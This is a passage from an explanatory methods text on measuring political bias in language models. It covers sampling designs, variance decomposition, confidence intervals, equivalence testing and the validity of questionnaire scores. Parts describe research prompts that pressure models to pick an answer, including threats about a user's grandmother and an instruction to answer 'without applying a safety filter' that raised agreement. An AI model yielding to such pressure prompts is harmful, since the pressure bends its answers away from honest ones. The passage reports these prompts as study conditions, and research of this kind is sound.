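| German | 5.5 | 3.5 |

A researcher who starts with the plain English prompt and changes one factor at a time will test only the polite English and plain German prompts. Both score 5.5, the same as the plain English prompt, so the researcher will report that neither language nor politeness matters. But the untested polite German prompt scores two points lower, which changes the stance from for to against.

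Testing all four combinations reveals the problem only if the researcher looks at the score for each combination. Politeness lowers the score by two points in one language and has no effect in the other, so averaging over the two languages gives a one-point drop that occurs in neither. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, (3.5 − 5.5) − (5.5 − 5.5) = −2.

Testing every combination of two factors with two options each takes four prompts. The number grows quickly with more factors, so researchers soon have to test only a sample of the combinations.

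### 300 configurations out of 134,400

The Political Compass study by Debevc and colleagues shows how to choose such a sample. They varied eight factors:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Language | 14 |
| Introductory text about the test, or none | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 5 |
| Whether the question or the list of answers comes first | 2 |
| Style of the answer labels, such as A or 1 | 4 |
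| Version of the answer list, with texts or labels reversed | 4 |
| Short or long description of an assigned political role | 2 |
| Wording of that description | 5 |

Multiplying the options gives 134,400 combinations. The last two factors apply only when the model plays a role, so only 13,440 combinations apply when it answers as itself. Testing all 134,400 on 62 statements would take about 8.3 million evaluations for one model in one role. Debevc and colleagues instead drew 300 combinations for each model, role and level of numerical precision, which takes 18,600 evaluations each time.

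They chose the 300 configurations by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which for factors like these works much like dealing cards. The researcher makes a deck of 300 cards for each factor, divided as evenly as possible among its options. The language deck has 21 or 22 cards for each of the 14 languages, and the label deck has 75 for each of the four styles. The researcher shuffles each deck separately, then deals one card from each to make a configuration, and continues until the decks run out.

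If the researcher picked every option at random instead, a given language could easily appear 13 or 30 times. Latin hypercube sampling removes that imbalance, and each run still provides information about every factor. Changing one factor at a time would require 35 configurations, the standard one plus 34 with a single change. With 300 runs, the researcher could test each configuration only about nine times, whereas the Latin hypercube design tests each label style 75 times and in many different settings.

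The design therefore gives good estimates of a model's average position over these prompts and of each factor's average effect. Debevc and colleagues report each effect as a standard deviation in compass points, for example 0.5 to 0.8 points for language.

The sample of 300 configurations is much less suited to estimating interactions. There are 70 pairings of a language with an instruction, so each occurs about four times. Adding the introductory text makes 420 combinations, so at least 120 are missing from the sample. If German and a polite instruction lowered the score only when used together, as in the example above, the analysis would attribute part of the drop to each factor's average effect and the rest to the "residual". Debevc and colleagues say that the sample can't identify every interaction, and recommend separate follow-up tests of the largest ones.

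Two samples drawn separately are also hard to compare. The researchers ran a second experiment, in English only, in which the models wrote a free answer before choosing an option. They drew a new sample of 300 configurations for it, and for each model only 12 of these exactly matched configurations from the main experiment. Using the same English configurations in both experiments would have made far more of the runs comparable.

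### Splitting the variation into its parts

A score can vary because the model is undecided or because the prompt changed. Debevc and colleagues separate the two with a standard result called the law of total variance:

Var(*C*) = E[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var(E[*C* | *s*])

Here *C* is the score and *s* is the prompt configuration. The first term on the right is how much the score varies when the prompt stays the same, averaged over all prompts. The second is how much the expected score varies from prompt to prompt.

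Suppose a questionnaire has three statements, the score is the number of statements the model agrees with, and there are two wordings of the instruction. The model answers each statement in a new conversation, with these probabilities of agreeing:

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Statement 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Statement 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Expected score | 2.1 | 1.3 |
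| Variance at this wording | 0.61 | 0.69 |

An answer with probability *p* of agreeing has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance for wording A is 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.61. The answer uncertainty is the average variance for the two wordings, 0.65. The expected scores, 2.1 and 1.3, each lie 0.4 from their mean of 1.7, so the variance across prompts is 0.4² = 0.16. The total variance is 0.65 + 0.16 = 0.81, and the wording accounts for about 20 percent of it.

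Repeating the prompts reduces only the answer uncertainty. Averaging 30 runs of each wording lowers it to 0.65 / 30 = 0.02, but the variance across prompts is still 0.16. A study that repeats one wording many times can therefore report a very narrow margin of error around a number that would change with another wording.

Answer uncertainty can be large in a real questionnaire. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the scoring of the Political Compass. Under their reconstruction, the economic score of a respondent who guesses at random has a variance of 3.91, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The standard deviation on the social axis is about 1.2 points. A model that guesses could therefore score well to the left or right of the centre on a single test.

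Kunievsky and Evans add a third part, the variation due to what the prompt asks for. If a model responds to content, its answers should vary a lot between requests and little between wordings of the same request. Huang and colleagues applied this to political statements. When they turned active sentences into passive ones, the variance in Gemma 3 12B's answers was 1.36 between statements, 0.19 between wordings (about 12 percent of the total) and 0.05 between repeated replies.

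### Why always taking the likeliest answer hides uncertainty

A researcher might set the temperature to zero to avoid answer uncertainty, so that the model always gives its most likely answer. In the three-statement example, the model would then agree with all three statements under wording A and only the first under wording B, giving scores of 3 and 1. These scores would be the same on every repeat, apart from the server effects described earlier.

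The answer uncertainty is now zero, but the variance across prompts has risen from 0.16 to 1 because each score is one point above or below the mean. The probability of agreeing with statement 2 fell only moderately, from 0.7 to 0.4, but this switched the answer from agreement to disagreement. Someone who used only wording A would see three firm agreements and have no reason to suspect any uncertainty.

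Debevc and colleagues found this pattern when they recalculated the scores of their four largest models at temperatures from 0 to 2. The total variation stayed roughly the same, but as the temperature rose, more of it came from uncertainty at a fixed prompt and less from small changes to the prompt. The shift was large in the Qwen models and small in the Gemma models, whose probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore used a temperature of 1 for their main results.

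Miller reaches the same conclusion by calculation. If the probability of one answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the variance between questions is 1/12. Taking only the most likely answer rounds every probability to 0 or 1, which triples that variance to 1/4. Rounding can also shift the average. For probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

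Temperature zero is still the right setting for studying a product that runs at temperature zero. Otherwise, reading the next-token probabilities is better, or sampling many replies if the probabilities aren't available. Chen and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, so some of the instability they found in the smaller models may come from nearly tied votes that almost any change would have flipped.

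### How many statements a flip rate needs

Suppose a model answers 38 statements in two wordings and has a flip rate of 15 percent. The usual 95 percent interval for a share *p* of *n* statements is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which gives 0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 38), or 15 percent ± 11 points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 26 percent. Narrowing the margin to ±5 points would take about 196 statements. The 239 statements that Ceron and colleagues collected are enough for this, but neither the Wahl-O-Mat nor the Political Compass Test comes close.

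Even a margin of ±11 points is slightly too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and counted how often such intervals contained them. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The formula fails completely when no answers flip, because it gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which common statistics software provides. For 38 statements, it runs from about 7 to 30 percent if six answers flip and from 0 to 9 percent if none do. So even if no answers flip on the Wahl-O-Mat, a flip rate of one in eleven on similar statements is still plausible.

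Collecting more replies to each statement doesn't make up for having too few statements. Thirty replies to each of 38 statements make 1,140 replies, but replies to the same statement tend to agree, so a formula that treats all 1,140 as independent gives a margin of error that is far too small. Translations of the same statement cause the same problem. Miller reports that on a mathematics test with each question in several languages, accounting for the grouping made the standard error 1.9 times as large.

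All these intervals treat the statements as a sample from a larger set of political statements. A researcher who makes a claim only about the 38 statements in the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat has tested all of them, so the remaining uncertainty is in the model's replies, and more repeats reduce it.

### Comparing paired answers

Because every condition uses the same statements, researchers can compare answers statement by statement. When answers have two possible values, they can use *McNemar's test*, which counts only the pairs that differ. Suppose a model answers 100 statements in English and German, and its answers differ on 12. It agrees only in English on ten of these and only in German on two. If the language made no difference, each of the 12 would be equally likely to go in either direction. A split at least as uneven as ten to two would then have a probability of about 4 percent, so there is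 some evidence that the model agrees less in German.

McNemar's test detects a net shift in one direction, so it can't show that individual answers are stable. If the 12 changed answers had split evenly, with six in each direction, the test would have detected no shift, even though just as many answers had changed.

It can also compare the flips with the repeat baseline. In the earlier example, 12 answers flipped in German and 10 flipped when the researcher reran the English prompts. Suppose that four statements flipped both times. Then eight flipped only in German and six only in the repeat, a split that could easily arise by chance. If the repeat had produced one flip, on a statement that also flipped in German, the split would be 11 to 0, which has a probability of about 0.1 percent of arising by chance.

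### Showing that a change is small

A small or noisy study will often miss a real effect, so finding no significant difference doesn't prove that a model's opinions are stable. To claim stability, researchers have to say in advance how large a change they would tolerate, then show that the data rule out anything larger. The standard method, *two one-sided tests*, checks separately for an increase and a decrease beyond that margin. At the usual 5 percent level, this is equivalent to checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies inside the margin.

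Suppose the margin is 0.10 on the scale from −1 to +1. Four different results are possible:

| 90% interval for the change | Includes zero? | Inside ±0.10? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0.09 | Yes | Yes | Any change is within the margin |
| −0.14 to 0.18 | Yes | No | The study can't tell |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | No | Yes | There is a change, but a tolerable one |
| 0.12 to 0.30 | No | No | The change is too large |

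The top two rows could both come from an average change of 0.02 over 38 statements, with a standard deviation across statements of about 0.25 in one case and 0.6 in the other. Reporting only "no significant difference" for both would hide this difference in spread.

The third row is common in large studies. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a margin of ±10 percentage points between the languages. On 900 matched puzzles, McNemar's test found a difference in four models, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points. All 12 models that scored high enough to be compared stayed within the margin.

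The choice of margin largely decides the result, so it needs a reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set it at 5 points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test at 3 and 7 points. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a study of an audio tool, could have used 0.44 points on a five-point scale under a rule of thumb, but chose a stricter 0.25. The interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so it only just fit within the stricter margin. The margin in *The Deterministic Horizon* is too generous for its purpose, because it tolerates differences of up to 5 points even though the paper treats an effect of 5 points as large enough to matter.

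In a political study, the margin for acceptable change should depend on the conclusion being tested. In the main run of the 2023 ChatGPT study, the Greens led the Nationalists by 34 points and the Socialists by 5. Allowing the lead to change by up to 10 points would be fine for testing the claim that ChatGPT was closer to the Greens than to the Nationalists, but useless for the claim about the Socialists, because a drop of more than 5 points would reverse the order.

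Similar margins can be applied to whole distributions of answers. Kunievsky and Evans count two wordings as equivalent if the distance between their answer distributions is no more than a chosen tolerance, *ε*. This detects a shift from steady fours to an even mix of ones and sevens, even though the average stays the same.

### What to do with unstable answers

The checks will show that the model's stance on some statements depends on the wording. Researchers can remove those statements, average over the wordings or report the spread. Suppose five wordings of one statement give scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2. Under the first option the statement is dropped, averaging gives 0.44, and the spread is −0.2 to 0.7.

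Ceron and colleagues analyse a model's politics using only statements that pass all of their reliability tests. They sample 30 replies to each prompt, leave out unclear ones, and calculate the share in favour. They then resample the replies 1,000 times to get a 95 percent interval for that share, and accept the answer as reliable only if 0.45 and 0.55 both lie outside the interval. With 30 clear replies, about 22 must take the same side to meet this criterion. The model must also take the same stance on paraphrases of the statement and when the answer labels swap places, and the opposite stance on its negation and semantic opposite.

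The share of statements that passed the sampling test alone ranged from about 40 percent for Mistral 7B to over 80 percent for Llama 2 70B. In every model except GPT-3.5, results for statements that passed all the tests varied less between the six instructions, which suggests that the filter removes noise.

Keeping only the statements on which a model's answer passes every test discards its behaviour on issues where it has no firm stance, which can make the model look more partisan. Suppose 16 of 40 statements pass, and the model takes the left-wing side on 12 of them, or 75 percent. If its answers to the other 24 split evenly, the figure for all 40 is 60 percent. Two models will also usually pass on different statements, so a difference between their results may come from the different issues being compared. Comparing them only on statements that both passed avoids this but leaves an even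 smaller set. Adding tests also shrinks the set. If an answer has a 95 percent chance of passing each test independently, 77 percent of answers pass all of five tests and 60 percent pass all of ten. Reports of filtered results should therefore always include the number of statements removed and their topics.

Averaging a statement's scores across prompts, as Debevc and colleagues do, keeps every statement in the analysis and suits a claim about a model's general position. But it hides disagreement between wordings. A statement that scores 0.6 in one wording and −0.6 in another averages zero, the same as a statement on which the model is always neutral. The average also depends on which prompts the researchers included, and hardly any users talk to a model in an equal mixture of 14 languages.

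The range from the lowest to the highest score shows how far the result depends on the prompt, which matters most when a single bad answer could do harm. But it doesn't show which scores are typical, and one badly written variant can set the lower end. The range also widens as researchers try more wordings. If the scores follow a bell curve, it averages 3.1 standard deviations for ten wordings and 5.0 for a hundred, so a more thorough study makes the same model look less stable. Reporting the interval that contains the middle 90 percent of scores largely solves this.

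These methods work well together. A report can give the average, the range of the middle 90 percent of results, and a list of the statements that changed sides. This takes little more space than a single score and lets readers apply their own filter.

### A short checklist

1. Write down the claim, the changes to be tested, the tolerated margin and the result that would refute the claim before collecting any answers.
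2. Write at least two versions of each change, and have someone check their meaning without seeing the model's answers.
3. Include changes that should reverse the stance, and test the scoring on simulated respondents.
4. Run the original prompts again, unchanged, as often as the altered ones.
5. Mix the conditions in random order, and record the model version, date, temperature and statement identifiers.
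6. Vary several factors together if the claim covers many kinds of prompt, and follow up any combination that looks unusual.
7. Compare answers statement by statement, and count statements, not replies, when calculating the margin of error.
8. Claim stability only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.
9. Publish every answer, including refusals and the statements that a filter removed.

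## Whether stable answers show a real political position

A model can pass every robustness check without having a political position, because the checks establish only that its answers are reliable. To show that the answers are also a valid measure of a political position, researchers need to argue that they stay the same because of what the statements propose.

A test that gives unreliable results is less likely to be valid. If a model supports a wealth tax in one wording and opposes it in another with the same meaning, the two answers can't both reflect its position.

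Reliable answers are enough to support the claim that a model rates the Wahl-O-Mat statements much as the Greens do, because that claim only describes the answers. Calling the model left-wing also implies something about how it will behave in other tasks, such as summarising a budget debate, so researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire to support that claim.

### Steady answers without political content

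A tendency to agree can look like a set of stable opinions. Osman and colleagues asked models about posts by politicians from governing and opposition parties, and counted only stances that a model expressed consistently in several formats. In the five countries for which they report results (the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Palestine), the Israeli model DictaLM 2.0 never opposed any political group. The researchers interpret this as a general tendency to agree, which their consistency filter did not remove.

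A prompt can also create such a tendency. One of the introductory texts that Debevc and colleagues tested includes an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this text moved the social score in the authoritarian direction in all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Average agreement rose by 1.32 steps on the four-answer scale for a statement about racial superiority, by 1.22 for one about the advantages of a one-party state and by 1.20 for one about astrology. A more authoritarian outlook could explain the increase for the one-party state but hardly the one for astrology, so it is more likely that the models agreed with the statements regardless of their content.

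This result casts doubt on a figure from the same study. Debevc and colleagues report that a model that always chooses "strongly disagree" gets an authoritarian score of +4.36. That would be right only if disagreement counted as authoritarian on most social statements, in which case a more agreeable model should usually have become more libertarian. The figure may instead be the score for always choosing "strongly agree".

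A model can also land at the centre because its answers don't depend on what the statements say. The table shows the share of each model's most likely answers that Debevc and colleagues found to be left or libertarian. The expected share is 0.50 if the content of the statements has no influence.

| Model | Share of economic answers pointing left | Share of social answers pointing libertarian |
|---|---|---|
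| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 |

A share of 0.71 on the 18 economic statements means that about 13 answers lean left and five lean right. The smallest Gemma model gives nine left-leaning and nine right-leaning answers.

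A voter with mixed views could take the left-wing side on nine statements and the right-wing side on the other nine, so an even split doesn't prove that the answers reflect no political position. But Gemma 3 1B stayed at 0.50 on both axes in every political role the researchers assigned, from left-wing libertarian to right-wing authoritarian. If the statements and the role had influenced its answers, the share should have changed. In the largest Gemma model, 84 percent of economic answers were left-wing in the left-wing libertarian role, and 77 percent were right-wing in the right-wing authoritarian role.

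Another test would be to compare the answers to individual statements. The voter with mixed views would take the left-wing side on the same nine statements each time, while a model that ignored the content would take it on a different nine when the answer list changed.

The largest Gemma model also shows how a deliberately moderate respondent differs from one with no political position. When given a centrist role, it mostly took the same sides on economic statements as it did without a role, but more mildly. Its share of "strongly" answers fell from 61 to 21 percent, while the share of answers that leaned left fell only from 71 to 64 percent.

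### Whether questionnaire scores predict other behaviour

If a compass score measures a political position, it should relate to what the model does in other tasks. Debevc and colleagues tested this by assigning models political roles and then giving them two classification tasks.

The roles had a large effect on the questionnaire scores. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a role, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. The models also judged whether 13,320 texts were hate speech against one of ten groups, such as Muslims, women or white people. Here the choice of role and its wording each accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the average probability of "hate", on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a much smaller effect than one would expect from the compass scores, though it could change the verdict on a borderline text.

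In the second task, the models judged whether each of 30 debate topics was worded positively or negatively towards its subject. Left-wing and right-wing roles lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 9.9 and 11.1 percentage points, while a centrist role lowered it by only 2.6.

These experiments show what happens when a researcher pushes one model towards different positions. They don't show whether a model that scores left-wing without an assigned role moderates content differently from one that scores right-wing. The eight models come from only two families and mostly lean the same way, so comparing them couldn't answer that question.

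Questionnaire results can also be compared with users' impressions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. This matches the usual questionnaire result and is some evidence that the questionnaires detect something real. However, users may also react to tone and emphasis, which questionnaires don't measure.

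### What changed when models did not have to choose

Röttger and colleagues made the best-known early challenge to questionnaire results. They gave the Political Compass Test to ten models from 2023, at first listing the four answers without telling the models to pick one. The two versions of Mistral 7B picked an answer for 71 and 76 percent of the statements, and Llama 2 13B for 45 percent. Three of the four GPT models never picked one, and the fourth did so once. Yet all 12 studies they reviewed had tested some version of GPT-3.5, and ten had used prompts meant to force a choice.

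Of 100 sampled replies without a valid answer, only six were outright refusals. Although 95 said that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 gave arguments for one. A person might answer a difficult political question in much the same way, but the test can't record such an answer.

Röttger and colleagues then tried four ways of forcing a choice, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers to at least 81 percent of the statements, while the GPT-4 models gave few or none. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Whether a model received a political score therefore depended partly on how it responded to these prompts.

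Small changes to the opening question also changed the scores. Across ten versions, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on", GPT-3.5 ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) and Mistral from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Both distances are greater than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test makers' 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14, although both models always scored in the left-libertarian quarter.

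In the final experiment, the models wrote free-form texts such as blog posts, still under instructions to take a clear stance, and GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing with the statement, disagreeing or neither. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 statements in most of its multiple-choice answers but disagreed with them in most of its written texts, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

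This one-sided pattern suggests that the format changed how readily the models agreed, rather than their politics. The format still affected GPT-3.5's political results, with 85 percent of its changes on social statements going towards the libertarian side and two thirds of its changes on economic statements going towards the right.

### Newer comparisons of answer formats

Newer models' scores also change when they write an answer before choosing an option. In the English-only experiment by Debevc and colleagues, writing a reply in ordinary chat first moved the average score 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction, although shifts of this size could be due to the particular models tested. With Qwen's reasoning mode switched on, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points. These sizes are rough because both comparisons use the 12 matching prompt configurations per model.

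Free writing had moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral to the right on economic statements, but here the economic scores moved left, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one format to the other. Mistakes in matching replies to options probably weren't the main cause, because the chosen option agreed with the stance stated in the text in 95 percent of cases where both were clear.

A larger comparison covers Qwen with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the scores scattered over about half the area, so this method was more reliable. The average economic score also moved 0.33 points to the left, so the steadier method wasn't just measuring the same position more precisely. The two modes used different temperatures and length limits, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

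Osman and colleagues compared formats on material closer to what people discuss online. They collected 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries and translated them into English where necessary. Each model answered five multiple-choice questions about a post, such as whether it agreed with the post or supported its position. It also wrote a reply to the post and a separate comment to accompany a quotation of it.

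They examined 2,000 cases from Gemma 3 12B in detail. In 1,460 of these, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers gave the same stance. That stance matched the written reply in 59.8 percent of the 1,460 cases and the quotation comment in 55.4 percent. The two written formats appear to have matched each other in 75.8 percent. (Osman and colleagues attribute that figure to multiple choice and quotation, for which they had already given 55.4 percent.)

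On this reading, the two written texts agreed with each other but not with the multiple-choice stance in 393 cases, or 27 percent. A researcher who used only multiple choice would have counted all of these as stable. All three formats gave the same stance in 714 cases, or 36 percent of the original 2,000.

Two annotators examined 90 answers from 30 cases of disagreement to find the causes. The model that classified the written texts had made only three errors. Of the 90 answers, 22 had a weak or qualified stance, ten addressed a side issue instead of the post's main claim, nine cited a lack of context in the post, and five, all multiple-choice, were refusals to take a position. Much of the disagreement was therefore between a clear stance and a hesitant one, or came from answers to side issues.

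Training a model to follow instructions can have a similar effect on consistency scores. It lowered agreement among Gemma 3 12B's five multiple-choice answers from 60.8 to 49.5 percent. When Osman and colleagues left out neutral and unsure answers, agreement barely changed, from 67.8 percent before the training to 68.2 percent after it. The trained model gave neutral answers more often, but it didn't contradict itself more.

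In the parliamentary study by Chen and colleagues, changing the voting instruction flipped some individual votes, but each model's closeness to the parties remained stable. However, none of the rewordings reversed the meaning of a motion. A model that voted for every motion would therefore have passed this stability test, and it would have appeared closest to whichever parties supported the most motions.

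Two analyses of the same votes also gave different results for the models' politics. On the 2,701 Dutch motions, the models agreed most with left-progressive parties. Chen and colleagues then estimated the models' positions on the scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate party positions. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a party's ratings from its votes and applied it to the language models. On the cultural axis, where low scores are progressive, the main progressive parties scored about 1 to 2 and the language models about 5 to 6, near the Christian Democrats. Inconsistent voting may have pulled the models away from the progressive end. The models still leaned left when the Dutch motions were reworded, but their position on cultural issues depends on the analysis.

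### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

Two leading developers published political-bias tests in late 2025. Both measure whether a chatbot treats opposing sides alike, not where it falls on a left–right scale.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow part of everyday use. The company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A neutral question about the US border asks about security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version says that the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

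OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the replies from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and about 30 percent less bias in the GPT-5 models. Charged liberal questions increased bias more than charged conservative ones.

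That difference is hard to interpret because the five versions are not paraphrases of each other. In one set about family, the neutral version is "Are young moms happy?", while the charged liberal version contains the accusation that conservatives use "family values" to take away women's rights. These questions differ in subject as well as slant, and both may affect the score.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. "All replies" includes those about recipes and computer code. If one reply in 100 concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all replies would be 1 percent of the political ones.

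Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Each pair contains similar requests from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic health-care policies and one about Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

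The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Small differences between them mean little, partly because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without the standing instructions that the other models received, and Anthropic notes that such instructions can noticeably change the result. Among newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent in April 2026, according to AI Productivity.

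Using a model as the grader raises the question of validity again. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict on 92 percent of the pairs, even though they applied somewhat different ideas of even-handedness. Human graders in a similar test agreed on only 85 percent. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply looked helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

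A model can do well on tests of even-handedness and still lean left on a questionnaire such as the Wahl-O-Mat, because someone with firm opinions can write equally good essays for both sides. A left-leaning Wahl-O-Mat result therefore doesn't show that the model will favour one side when it helps users.

### What unstable answers mean

Röttger and colleagues' title suggests that the Political Compass Test may work like a spinning arrow when a language model takes it. Taken literally, this would mean that an unstable model has no opinion to measure. That describes Gemma 3 1B well, but it doesn't fit the two models in the paper's wording experiment. If an arrow spun at random, ten results would all land in the same quarter of the chart about once in 260,000 attempts. GPT-3.5 also never contradicted itself on 39 of the 62 statements. The stable part isn't necessarily political, though, because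 a steady habit of answering could also keep a model in one quarter. Röttger and colleagues place the models somewhere between a single stable persona and a collection of possible characters.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that question wording affects human answers, but call the instability of models "clearly much more extreme". They cite survey research on people but did not give people the same prompts. The 2024 study of European party statements tested both people and models. The six students in it contradicted themselves on some negated statements, though less often than the models did.

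A few contradictory answers don't prove that a model has no political opinions. If one contradiction were enough to disprove an opinion, most voters would have none. But this doesn't justify treating 1,000 replies from one model like a poll of 1,000 voters. Voters' individual errors partly cancel out, and pollsters can check their results against an election. Replies from one model share the same tendencies, so collecting more of them can repeat the same error, and there is no election result to check them against.

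Debevc and colleagues defend a middle position. They regard a single run as unreliable, but think that an average over many prompts gives an honest estimate of where a model lands under a particular test design. The parliamentary results support them, because the models' closeness to the parties survived many flipped votes. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose an answer is the sum of three parts:

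answer = *s* + *f* + *e*

Suppose a model's measured answer is *s* + *f* + *e*, where *s* is the model's stance, *f* is an effect of the multiple-choice format, and *e* is an effect of the particular wording that averages zero. If *s* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.3, the average over 300 wordings will be close to 0.5, with a small margin of error. Another 300 multiple-choice prompts would also average about 0.5 instead of 0.2, because the format effect would still be present. The average describes a real tendency in how the model answers multiple-choice prompts, but only other formats can show whether the model has the same tendency outside them.

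A stricter approach counts only the statements on which a model's stance stays the same through every change the researchers try, as Ceron and colleagues did in 2024 and Osman and colleagues do with politicians' posts. This keeps random answers out of the results, but a stance that passes may still reverse under a change they didn't try. Mistral agreed with one Political Compass statement in all ten multiple-choice wordings and disagreed with it in all ten writing tasks. A filter that used only the multiple-choice wordings would have counted the agreement as a stable opinion.

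The filter can also discard most of the evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported four of 100 posts from Russia's ruling party and opposed 17, so the other 79 were left out of both counts. For posts from the Russian opposition, it supported 42 and opposed two. This is good evidence that the model favours the opposition's posts, but we can infer little from it about how the model would respond to a typical post from the ruling party.

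The remaining view is that a change in answers across contexts can itself be the behaviour worth measuring. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations where people use them, and making "local" claims about those situations instead of global claims about a model's values. Chen and colleagues measured such a change by showing models each motion with no party named, then with each party named as its source. Their index is the change in support, in percentage points. If a model supported 60 percent of motions with no party named and 45 percent of the same motions when they were attributed to one party, its index for that party would be −15.

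GPT-4o mini rarely changed its vote when the instruction changed, but in all three countries it supported motions less often when the prompt attributed them to right-wing parties. The model would have looked stable in a test that only reworded the instruction. People who ask a chatbot about a bill may well mention who proposed it, so the party's name could change the answer they get.

Not all variation matters to users in this way. Few people send a chatbot a list of answers labelled A to D, so a preference for A has little effect on them. And if every change in a model's answers counted as behaviour, no result could show that a measurement was faulty. OpenAI deals with this by deciding in advance what should stay the same. A reply may match the tone of a charged question, but its reasoning, coverage of the issue and factual basis should not depend on the question's slant. Under that rule,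 a reply that covers only the user's side is a fault in the model. When a compass score moves because a prompt asks for a "view" instead of an "opinion", the test could be at fault, and researchers would need to see the effect in ordinary conversations before blaming the model.
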